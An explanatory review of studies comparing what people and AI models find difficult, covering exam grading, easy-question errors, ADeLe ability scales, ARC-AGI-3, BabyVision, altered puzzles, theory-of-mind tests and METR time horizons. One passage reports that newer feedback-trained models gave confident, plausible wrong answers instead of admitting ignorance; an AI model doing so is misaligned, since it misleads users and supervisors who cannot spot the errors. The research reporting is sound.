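*Autoscoring Anticlimax* is the main evidence that human and machine difficulty can be unrelated. It combined 890 results on grading children's short written answers. After adjusting for model type, model size and question type, it estimated zero relation between how much human graders disagreed with each other and how much a model disagreed with them. Some of the questions that people graded most consistently were among the hardest for models to grade.

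The 890 results all concern the same ten questions, so they are less informative than 890 results would usually be. The 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.27 to 0.28, so a moderate relation in either direction remains possible.

Disagreement between graders is also an unusual measure of difficulty. It can be high because the marking instructions are vague, which more skill would not fix. Models agreed less with people on questions about reading passages than on science questions, and GPT-style models did worse than models that read the text in both directions. The study attributes these problems partly to children's unusual spelling and phrasing, which a teacher can usually understand. This could plausibly explain why the relation disappears, since it makes some questions harder for models but not for people. But the task was to judge other people's answers, so the result can't overturn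 the positive correlations on exams where models and students answer the same questions.

### Errors on easy questions in older models

Exams test a narrow range of abilities, and most of their questions are multiple choice. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) gave more varied tasks to 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. The models had to add numbers of up to 100 digits, unscramble anagrams, name the largest city within a given distance of another city, answer science questions and transform information, for instance by rearranging a timetable.

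The researchers put all five tasks on one scale of human difficulty, from 0 to 100. They looked for a simple property that tracked difficulty, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. They then asked people how likely an average person was to fail, and converted each property into an expected failure rate. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, a seven-letter anagram scored 50, and a 16-letter one scored 97. The scale therefore measures expected difficulty, which is useful for studying trust but is not the same as the actual failure rate.

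Every model's accuracy fell as questions got harder for people, and the correlations were high except for BLOOM models on addition. The paper calls this pattern difficulty concordance, meaning that a model's errors fall on the items people find hard. Surprisingly, the models still made errors on easy questions. After the researchers adjusted for guessing in science, no LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on even the easiest questions of any task. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty and changed little on the easy ones. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

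In one of the paper's examples, a model can add numbers of 50 digits or more but fails at "Add 3913 and 92". It may succeed if the user writes the same sum with a plus sign. Someone who has seen it add the long numbers would reasonably trust it with the short ones.

These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who counted easy questions that most of their models failed. Each model can occasionally fail an easy question without most models failing the same one. Anagrams and distances between obscure towns also resemble textbook material less than SAT questions do, so if the training view is right, models should be less reliable at them. Anagrams pose a further difficulty because tokens hide individual letters.

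The paper is mostly out of date as a description of current AI. Its models date from 2020 to 2023, and it excluded models that use tools or extended reasoning. A model that can run a short program will add 3913 and 92 correctly every time. In 2025, GPT-5 answered 98% of the SAT reading and writing questions in Li and colleagues' study.

The distinction between a high average score and a range of questions with no errors is still relevant. Nobody appears to have repeated the whole experiment, with the same scale of human expectations, on the strongest models of 2026. Ordinary exams can't replace it, because those models miss so few questions that it is hard to tell whether they fail mainly on the difficult ones. A repeat would need very many easy questions to detect an error rate of, say, one in a thousand.

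### Whether people noticed the errors

Difficulty concordance matters in practice because people can use it to decide which answers to check. If a model never failed on questions that seemed easy, a supervisor could accept those answers and check only the hard ones, provided they could recognise when those were wrong. In a second study, Zhou and colleagues tested whether people could recognise wrong answers by asking them to mark each model answer as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or to say that they were unsure.

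The most dangerous mistake is to accept a wrong answer as correct. The researchers looked for a range of difficulty in which people rarely did this, and found one only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams. Anagrams are easy to check because anyone can compare a proposed word with the letters, even if they couldn't have found it themselves. In the other tasks, people accepted too many wrong answers even when the questions were easy.

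People recognised that the hard questions were hard, but as difficulty rose and models made more errors, people did not reject correspondingly more answers. Even a perfect correlation between the questions people find hard and the questions models get wrong would therefore have been of limited help. People would have known that errors were likely on the hard questions, but they could not identify those errors.

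This problem was worse in the study's newer models, because they had almost stopped avoiding questions. Early models often gave responses that were obviously not answers, while later ones, which companies had trained on human feedback, tended to give plausible wrong answers. The study suggests that this training may have penalised answers that sounded uncertain. This is unsurprising on the training view, since a model that scores better for a confident guess than for admitting ignorance will learn to guess.

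Most of the participants were not experts, and a doctor checking medical answers would presumably do better. The study also gives no direct evidence about people who supervise today's models. But stronger models probably make one part of the problem harder, because their remaining errors are rarer and increasingly in subjects where few people can check the answer. The anagram result suggests that it is more useful for supervisors to ask how easily they can verify an answer than how hard they would have found the question.

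### Scales that do not depend on who takes the test

Correlations like those of Li and colleagues change whenever the set of models changes. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to avoid this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) by rating what each question demands. *Nature* published the work in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

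The method, called ADeLe, rates each question on 18 scales, from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and modelling other people's minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to complete it. The researchers wrote a description and three examples for each level, and GPT-4o used these to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing sets of tests. On a sample, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

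To measure one of a model's abilities, the researchers take the questions that demand that ability at least as much as any other. They plot the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit an S-shaped curve. The model's score is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For example, Llama 3.1 405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would reduce that percentage to below 40%, but the score would remain 4.3 because the success rate at each level would not change.

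The scales may explain why a single figure for human difficulty predicts machine errors so weakly. Of two questions that 40% of students fail, one may require an obscure fact and the other six steps of reasoning about familiar facts. A model with excellent knowledge and mediocre reasoning would pass the first and fail the second. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues found that knowledge scores depended mainly on model size, while reasoning models gained most in logic, quantitative problems, abstraction and, less predictably, social understanding. The correlation between human and machine difficulty could therefore change from one generation of models to the next, even on the same exam.

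The 18 ratings and an estimate of how easy the answer was to guess also predicted whether a model would succeed on individual questions. They predicted success better than methods that used only the text, on kinds of question not used to build the predictor. This suggests that models' errors are fairly predictable from what a question requires, even when the overall failure rate among students is a poor guide to them.

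ADeLe's levels, however, are judgments about what a question demands, and nobody checked them against students' failure rates on all 16,108 questions. A model that does worse at higher levels is struggling with questions that people would describe as more demanding. This is a reason to doubt an inversion within these subjects, but it is weaker evidence than results from an exam that thousands of people have taken.

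The claim that the scales do not saturate also needs some qualification, because the available questions have a maximum difficulty even though the scale has no upper limit. Once a model succeeds on nearly everything at level 5, the fitted curve can show only that its ability is somewhere above that level, and locating it more precisely requires harder questions. The paper allows for this and mentions adding questions at levels 7 or 8 for future systems. Unlike questions on a new ordinary exam, these would go on the same scale, so earlier results would keep their meaning.

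For Moravec's paradox, the most important gap in the collection is that the questions are all text, and most of the test sets require no spatial reasoning or modelling of other people's minds. The same is broadly true of medical licensing exams, the SAT and competition mathematics, so none of these results measures how well models see or move.

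## Simple puzzles and pictures that people solve and models miss

Exams leave out most of what people do without effort. Several research groups have tried to measure these abilities with puzzles and pictures that people handle easily and models get wrong. If Moravec's paradox still holds outside robotics, it should show up in these tests.

Two sets of simple puzzles that people solve and models miss came out in early 2026. ARC-AGI-3, from ARC Prize, consists of computer games without instructions. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) collects picture puzzles of the kind that children do.

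| Test | People | Best model at release | Later score in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 (March) | 100% | 0.26% | 99.9% |
| BabyVision (January) | 94.1% | 49.7% | 90.5% |

Models closed one gap and most of the other within months, although nearly every figure in the table needs some qualification.

### Games without instructions

The ARC-AGI series began in 2019, when the AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Making language models bigger hardly helped. In December 2024, ARC Prize announced a breakthrough by OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers. Models that answer straight away were still doing badly on these puzzles in March 2026. A harder set, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025, and reasoning models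 made progress on that too.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with turn-based games. According to *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, the player gets no rules or stated goal and has to find out by trial how each game works and what counts as a win. In ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.5 still scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

The human score of 100% does not mean that everyone finished every game. According to the forum user brianpeiris, ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them completed it. Many games had six or more successes, but most people may have failed some of the others. The very low model scores may partly reflect inefficient play, because the test measures how many actions a player takes as well as whether the player finishes.

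The gap closed suddenly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, a system built around a general model, as scoring 100% on the public demonstration games on 29 July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then scored 99.9% on games outside that public set, less than nine months after the launch. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even once models could finish the games. The human figures come from about 500 members of the public and count only the players who completed each level, which makes the comparison harder for Astra.

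Astra's score depended heavily on its memory. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, a model keeps only the notes it writes, and Astra's best score was 62.7%. The 99.9% came from a set-up that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. In that set-up, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", so memory seems to have mattered more than extra reasoning. People remember their earlier moves without writing notes, so the second set-up is arguably the fairer comparison. ARC Prize still doesn't regard the result as proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

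### Picture puzzles for young children

BabyVision contains 388 questions of 22 kinds. Chen and colleagues took examples from textbooks for children under 12 and from standard tests of visual development, then searched the internet for similar pictures. Sixteen adults with degrees answered the whole set. Twenty children at each of ages 3, 6, 10 and 12 answered a 20-question version.

Most of the models did worse than the average three-year-old on the short version. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of them, did better than the three-year-olds but was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. On a test of this length 20 points is only four questions, and all the children came from one school, so the ages are a rough guide. The full set gives firmer figures:

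| Kind of question | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting blocks in a 3D stack | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Solving a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Following tangled lines to their ends | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Finding the same figure again | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Unfolding a cube | 77.8% | 41.7% | 37.5% |
| Continuing a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |

Even within BabyVision, the kinds of question that adults found hardest were not the ones Gemini 3 Pro did best on. The rank correlation between the adults' accuracy and the model's across all 22 kinds is about +0.30, although 22 is too few to rule out chance. The inversion appears only when BabyVision is compared with something else, such as a medical exam, which is also the pattern in the invented example of exam questions and household tasks.

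One question shows three pieces of rubbish joined to three coloured bins by tangled lines. Gemini 3 Pro described the route of each line in words, but it switched to the wrong line at a crossing and swapped the bins for two of the items. Chen and colleagues think that models lose fine detail when they turn a picture into a description. If so, models should do better when they can draw their answers. But the best of three image generators solved only 18% of the questions that they adapted for drawing, and none of the mazes. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the image generators are different systems from the ones that failed in words.

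Scores rose quickly after January. LLM Stats' *BabyVision Leaderboard* listed Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 68.5% by June. In July Moonshot published scores of 90.5% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, 88.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 85.7% for its own Kimi K3. These models could run Python programs to enlarge part of a picture or trace a line pixel by pixel. Training on similar puzzles may have helped too. Chen and colleagues had collected 1,400 training examples, and companies could produce more in the same way.

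### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

BabyVision's questions might be hard for models simply because they are pictures. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind and Princeton, found a similar weakness in text. The researchers took 97 well-known puzzles and changed a few words in each so that the answer became obvious. One of the altered puzzles goes roughly like this:

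> A hundred closed lockers stand in a row. One person opens them all. A second person then closes every second one. How many lockers are open?

The answer is 50, but Google's Gemini answered 10, which is the right answer to the original puzzle. In that version, a hundred people take turns, the third changing every third locker, the fourth every fourth and so on, until only the lockers with square numbers are open.

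OpenAI's o1 made the same kind of mistake on an altered version of the "Linda problem", which psychologists use to show that people misjudge probabilities. The altered version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the feminist movement. o1 chose the bank teller and explained the error people usually make.

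Every model did worse on the easy versions:

| Model | Original puzzles | Easy versions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% |
| o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% |

This looks like a small-scale inversion, but the way the researchers made the puzzles exaggerates it. They told each writer to check that large models still got the altered puzzle wrong, and to try again if the models got it right, so the percentages don't show how often models fail on simplified puzzles in general. The researchers also judged for themselves that the answers were obvious, without testing the puzzles on people. They are probably right about the locker puzzle, but a hurried reader who knows the Linda problem might well make the same mistake as o1.

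The researchers also rewrote 64 of the easy puzzles with a new setting and the same logic, such as turning chameleons into football fans. All the models they tested did better on these, which they take as evidence that models had memorised the originals. But they kept a rewritten puzzle only if the model that wrote it could also solve it, so the two sets differ in more than wording. The wrong answers are stronger evidence of memorisation. It is hard to see why a model would say 10 for the lockers unless it was reproducing the answer to the original. Of o1's 97 solutions, 22 were wrong and nearly identical to the solution of the original puzzle, which is the kind of failure the training view predicts.

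The gap was already shrinking in 2025. On the same 64 puzzles, o3 scored 73% on the originals and 75% on the easy versions, so the inversion had disappeared on this set.

The rest of the paper covers tasks that the researchers call easy but tedious, such as counting words in a passage, evaluating long logical formulas and planning trips between many cities. Models did worse as these tasks got longer, partly because small errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without a mistake only 37% of the time, and the same is true of a person. o1's accuracy fell below 40% when it had to count three or more words in very long passages, and most people would probably miss a few as well. If difficulty for people is measured by how often they fail, these tasks aren't clearly easy.

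### What other people can see and know

In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) make the most explicit recent claim for Moravec's paradox in language models. They tested 22 models on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want, feel and perceive. The test has more than 8,500 multiple-choice questions across 46 tasks.

Tong and colleagues measured human difficulty by the share of questions on which two trained graduate students chose the same answer. On most tasks, the models' average accuracy was close to that share. On another group of tasks, the students agreed more than 90% of the time, while the models averaged between 30 and 80%. The models did worst on tasks about what another person perceives, averaging below 30% where the students always agreed.

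The median model scored about 20% on perception tasks, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Models must have picked certain wrong answers more often than chance, perhaps by describing a scene from the wrong person's viewpoint. But the tasks may contain few independent problems. To build one task about viewpoints, the researchers took five sets of examples and had a program swap the names of the objects, so a model that misunderstands one layout will fail many questions for the same reason.

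The averages also make current models look worse than they are, because they include small models from 2023. The best models in the study scored over 80% overall. But even GPT-5.1 scored only 62% on a task about whether somebody who has seen a thing knows about it, compared with 96% on one about hidden emotions, which children master later. Qwen-7B-Chat, an older and much smaller model, generally did better on the tasks that children learn later. On six tasks ordered from earliest learned to latest, it scored 5, 28, 52, 40, 68 and 71%.

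Tong and colleagues conclude that models imitate social understanding from text, without the grounding in perception that children have. The training view explains the order more simply, because novels and advice columns discuss hidden feelings at length, but hardly anybody writes down that a person who looked in the box knows what is in it.

### Does selection explain these failures?

Narayanan's objection about selected tasks applies to most of this evidence, most obviously to ARC-AGI, but the amount of selection varies. The people who wrote the altered puzzles checked each one against models. Chen and colleagues chose a subject in which they knew models were weak, but their published procedure doesn't include discarding questions that models solve. In *CogToM*, models scored between 90 and 100% on most questions from the kinds of task used in earlier tests of language models, and much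 lower on kinds that were new to such tests, as the objection predicts. But the researchers invented only four of the tasks themselves. Models averaged only about 60% on the "yummy-yucky" task, about whether someone else may like a food that you don't, which psychologists devised for a 1997 study of infants and not to expose weaknesses in language models.

Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, provide a better check. Economists who study effort have people do dull tasks on a computer and measure how much they get done. Belotti and colleagues wanted to know whether participants in online experiments could get a model to do the work instead. They gave screenshots of eight standard tasks to 23 models, with 20 attempts at each:

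| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Adding three numbers | 100% |
| Finding two numbers that sum to ten | 97.6% |
| Decoding letters with a key | 94.1% |
| Continuing a number sequence | 90.0% |
| Reading distorted text | 77.4% |
| Copying a string of special characters | 37.0% |
| Counting the zeros in a table | 27.2% |
| Solving a small sudoku | 25.0% |

Economists chose these tasks because they require effort from people, so the models' worst failures can't be the result of someone picking tasks to expose their weaknesses. Copying nine characters and counting zeros are slow for people but not difficult, and both look like examples of Moravec's paradox. Sudoku doesn't, because most people would find it harder than adding three numbers. Belotti and colleagues didn't test people on the tasks, so these comparisons rest on common sense.

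The experiment was also rather strict, since each answer, including any reasoning, had to fit within 2,048 tokens and the models couldn't run programs. A model that ran out of tokens failed the attempt. Even so, Gemini 3.1 Pro counted the zeros correctly in 85% of attempts and copied the string in 75%, while GPT-5.2 solved 85% of the sudokus. Each of these rates comes from only 20 attempts, so the true rates could easily be ten points higher or lower. Two clear exceptions out of eight tasks fit the milder claim of general agreement with striking exceptions.

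The number of these tests is weak evidence that a stronger inversion exists and that selection doesn't fully explain the results, because anyone who wanted tests that are hard for people and easy for computers could produce just as many, starting with long multiplication. How long the tests lasted used to be better evidence, but it is now much weaker. The first ARC-AGI puzzles stayed hard for models for about five years, until o3. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than nine months, and models took about six months to come within four points of adults on BabyVision.

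The failures are still informative because they cluster. Across psychologists' tasks about viewpoints, economists' tables of zeros and children's picture puzzles, models did worst where they had to work out exactly what is where. These collections come from separate traditions, so selection alone does not explain why models show the same weakness in all of them.

### Which gaps remain

Models have closed the gap with people on ARC-AGI-3, at least when they can keep their own memory. They have nearly closed it on BabyVision using Python, but those scores don't show how well the models see without it. On ZeroBench, another visual test in Kimi's comparison, Python raised Claude Fable 5's score from 23% to 46%. The best score on Kimi's own test of basic visual perception was 59.7%, though Kimi gives no human score for it. A model that needs a program to follow a line can still complete the task,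 but it may struggle where it has to react quickly, as a robot does.

The altered puzzles and the theory-of-mind tasks are harder to judge, because the strongest models tested in those two studies, o3 and GPT-5.1, are both from 2025. The other scores rose quickly, so the strongest models of late 2026 may no longer fail these tasks at the same rate.

The order in which models acquired these skills fits Moravec's paradox better than their latest scores do. Six months after AI succeeded at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, the best model Chen and colleagues tested was still behind six-year-olds at picture puzzles, and models took another six months to approach adults. Models therefore learned to follow a tangled line after they succeeded at competition mathematics, but only about a year after. GPT-5.5's score of 0.43% at exploring unfamiliar games was a poor predictor of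 later progress, because the task stopped being so difficult for machines within months.

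## Whether longer tasks are harder for AI agents, and in which fields

Exam questions and picture puzzles usually take people minutes, while most paid work takes hours or days. To compare people and AI on longer work, METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty for people by how long an expert needs to finish it. In software, AI agents do much worse on tasks that take people longer, whereas they would do better if the tasks that are hard for people were easy for AI. In written office work, length makes little difference. Even software tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty for an agent, which may always finish one two-hour task and never finish another.

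### Timing experts and fitting a curve

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method. It uses 170 tasks, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each scored by a program. Picking out the shell script from four files takes a person about three seconds. Fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another takes nearly an hour. One of the eight-hour tasks is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, so that it runs 30 times faster.

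The researchers timed professionals, who had about five years' experience on average, on most of the tasks. The professionals worked in the same software environment as the agents and earned bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the length is two hours, rather than the ordinary average of two and a half. The paper used more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and the researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks themselves.

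Each agent, meaning a language model with software that lets it run commands and see the results, attempted each task about eight times. The researchers turned partial scores into passes and failures by comparing them with human performance. For each agent they then fitted the curve

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (ln h − ln t))),

where t is the human time for the task, and h and β take the values that best fit the agent's passes and failures. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. This is close to the Rasch model, except that METR fixes each task's difficulty in advance from the human time.

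A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could share them out. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem.

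### A two-hour horizon and an eight-hour task

Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time was roughly five times shorter than the 50% horizon. An agent with a two-hour horizon should therefore succeed 80% of the time on 24-minute tasks. METR (2026) gives a formula for the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β).

For p = 80%, the bracket is 1/4, so (1/4)^(1/β) has to equal 1/5. This gives β = ln 4 / ln 5, or about 0.86. For an eight-hour task, ln 2 − ln 8 is −1.39, and multiplying by 0.86 gives −1.19. The chance of success is then 1 / (1 + exp(1.19)), or about 23%. The same curve gives the other figures here:

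| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 36% |
| 8 hours | 23% |
| 16 hours | 14% |

Each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. This agent's success rate therefore declines gradually, with no sharp drop at two hours. It would complete nearly a quarter of tasks that take a person eight hours, but fail one in five that take 24 minutes.

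The tasks that agents can complete with near-certainty are probably far shorter. Taken literally, the curve puts the 99% horizon at about 35 seconds. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short tasks and a few faulty tasks could ruin the estimate.

### How well human time predicts failure

Kwa and colleagues found a correlation of −0.91 between the models' average success rate and the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Tasks that are harder for humans therefore tend to be harder for the models too, with no sign of an inversion. This relation is far stronger than the one Li and colleagues found on exams, where the correlations were 0.13 to 0.39.

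Much of that contrast probably comes from the range of task lengths. METR's tasks run from one second to about 30 hours, a factor of roughly 100,000, and over such a range even a crude measure of difficulty will put most tasks in the right order. Averaging over models also strengthens the correlation. Success drops abruptly at about one minute, where one collection of tasks ends and another begins. The shorter tasks each need a single decision or a few typed words, while the longer ones require the agent to act, so some of the correlation may reflect the change in the kind of task and not its length.

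In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) estimated how difficult each task in an enlarged set of 228 is for machines, applying a model related to the Rasch model to METR's results for 26 AI systems. METR's curve has difficulty rising linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let it rise along any smooth curve instead, and this better predicted the results on tasks left out of the fitting.

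Their curve is close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that flat range, knowing how long a task takes a person gives little idea of how hard it is for an AI. So raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Some of the apparent progress of the GPT-4 era may have been easier to achieve than it looked.

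Like the exam correlations, the figure of 0.91 covers only one kind of work. An agent can solve every task in the original collection by editing text and typing commands, and most of the tasks require no vision.

### Tasks of the same length

METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, meaning that it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people that long. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every attempt at about a third, failed every attempt at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% therefore reflects both differences between tasks and varying results on the same task.

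Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all the systems. An AI's attempts at a task either all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. This would have happened about 60% of the time if METR's curve gave the right chance of success for every task and the attempts were independent. A failed task is therefore often one that the AI can't do, and running it again will help less than the estimated chance of success suggests.

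OpenAI reported a similar spread in its own research. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), published in November, estimated that the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 79% for checking on training runs. Agents failed 75% of the time at complex coding for inference software, which runs a finished model, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

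On the curve in the worked example, a task would have to become about 17 times longer for the success rate to fall from 79% to 25%. Knowing the kind of work can therefore help predict success as much as knowing whether it takes an afternoon or a week. The figure of 17 is rough because it assumes that OpenAI's agents have the same slope as the invented agent. OpenAI's estimates also cover work that its researchers chose to hand over, and they presumably hand over less of the work they expect an agent to fail at.

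The training view doesn't obviously predict this order. Inference code can be tested for speed and correctness, which should make it good for practice, while deciding whether a training run is healthy seems to depend more on judgment. Perhaps most checks on a training run are routine. The example at least shows that it is hard to apply the view to a job before seeing the results.

### Computer use and driving

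In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* compared horizons in different fields, using nine existing benchmarks and data on Tesla's self-driving software. Some benchmarks had only an overall published score for each model, which is not enough to estimate both the horizon and the slope. METR assumed that these benchmarks had the average slope from its own software tasks, which is almost exactly the slope in the worked example.

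The best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, competition mathematics and programming, and these horizons doubled every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use, where an agent has to operate ordinary programs or websites. If the programming horizon was 100 minutes, the computer-use horizon would be 1 to 2.5 minutes.

This looks like Moravec's paradox. Nearly any office worker can find a button and click on it, but OSWorld, the paper behind one of the two computer-use benchmarks, attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. However, horizons were about as short on WebArena, where agents could read the structure of a web page as text, so inaccurate clicking can't be the whole explanation, as METR acknowledges.

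The estimate for OSWorld is also shaky. METR took the human times from the lengths of demonstrations and divided them by people's success rate of 72% to allow for failures. It had only overall scores, so it had to assume the slope. An error in the slope matters most when a model's horizon is far from the typical task length.

The gap in 2025 is a poor guide to what agents can do at the end of 2026. Computer-use horizons were roughly two years behind those in software but growing at about the same rate. If a two-minute horizon doubles every four months, it passes an hour after 20 months, which would be about now. This is an extrapolation, and it applies only to tasks like those in the original benchmark. On the newer *OSWorld 2.0*, agents still had trouble with many tasks that were expected to be easy for people.

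Driving was the only physical skill in the comparison, and it improved more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months for Tesla's software. METR had to use a different method for driving, so the rate of improvement is easier to compare with other fields than the level of ability. Slow progress in driving follows from both the evolutionary view, since driving relies on perceptual skills that evolved long ago, and the training view, since each mile of practice on a real road takes time.

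METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely on skills that these benchmarks hardly test. Researchers may also build benchmarks mainly in fields where they expect progress soon, which would make AI progress look faster and more uniform than it is.

### Where length makes little difference

The time horizon is of little use on some benchmarks. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend, METR estimated that the model's success rate would fall below half only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes, or about 17 hours. But a person can skip to the relevant part of a video, so its length doesn't measure how long the task takes, and the estimate doesn't show that the model could do 17 hours of skilled work.

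METR then counted only the parts of each video that someone needs to see to answer the question, but GPT-4o-mini's accuracy still barely depended on length. METR suggests this is because a question about a long video doesn't require more steps of reasoning than one about a short video. Price was also a poor measure of difficulty on a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, where o1's success had no significant correlation with what the jobs paid.

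Mertens and colleagues found that models' success was only weakly related even to how long a task takes people. In their study of written work from thousands of job tasks, a tenfold increase in that time lowered the chance of a usable answer by only about 6.6 percentage points, from 60% to 53%. On the curve in the worked example, the same increase would lower a 60% chance to 17%. The relation was too weak to distinguish from zero in about half of the job families, and models did not do significantly better on longer tasks in any job family.

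The two results contradict each other less than they seem to. The workers reported how long the tasks take, and errors in such reports flatten the curve. Each model also gave a single written answer of limited length. A person may spend a day on a report because it takes time to read the material and type, but neither takes a model long. Debugging takes a day because each step depends on the one before, so errors can compound.

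Mertens and colleagues similarly interpret the slope as reflecting how many steps have to succeed one after another. If this is right, the time a task takes people predicts how hard it is for a machine when that time reflects the number of dependent steps, but predicts little when it reflects typing speed or the length of a video. This would also explain why task length matters so much in software.

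Their data suggest that progress in such work takes a different form. Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks, instead of suddenly becoming able to do tasks of a certain length. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the success rate of the best models on 90-minute tasks rose from about 60% to over 70%. An office worker would find it more useful to know that failures fell by a quarter than to know a time horizon.

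### Horizons longer than the tasks can measure

The most quoted figures come from METR's software tasks. The first four horizons below are those METR first published for the enlarged set. METR later corrected a mistake in the fitting, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
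| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |

For models released since 2023, the horizon doubled about every 131 days on METR's enlarged task set and every 165 days on the original one. The revision also raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%.

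The figure for Opus 4.6 surprised people who follow these measurements closely. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By March, Cotra considered that forecast much too conservative, but warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

The warning is justified because only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. It estimated the lengths of the other 26, and no task is longer than about 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

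Including or excluding a few tasks can change a model's measured time horizon by hours. When METR left out the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to about 7. The model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks. Anthropic said that it had not trained on them, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine.

An agent can get a longer time horizon by being less reliable at simple tasks. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it stays above 50% success up to longer task lengths. This effect is a defect in a measure that people use to track progress.

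*How to game the METR plot* makes a related criticism of the 2025 results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and on none lasting two to four, yet the fitted curve put its horizon at 59 minutes. The essay objects to drawing conclusions about AI timelines or the race between countries from just 14 samples. This is a fair criticism of how people used the figure, and the wide intervals in the table support it. It is less damaging to the long-run trend, because going from minutes to hours is too large a change for any of these disputes to explain.

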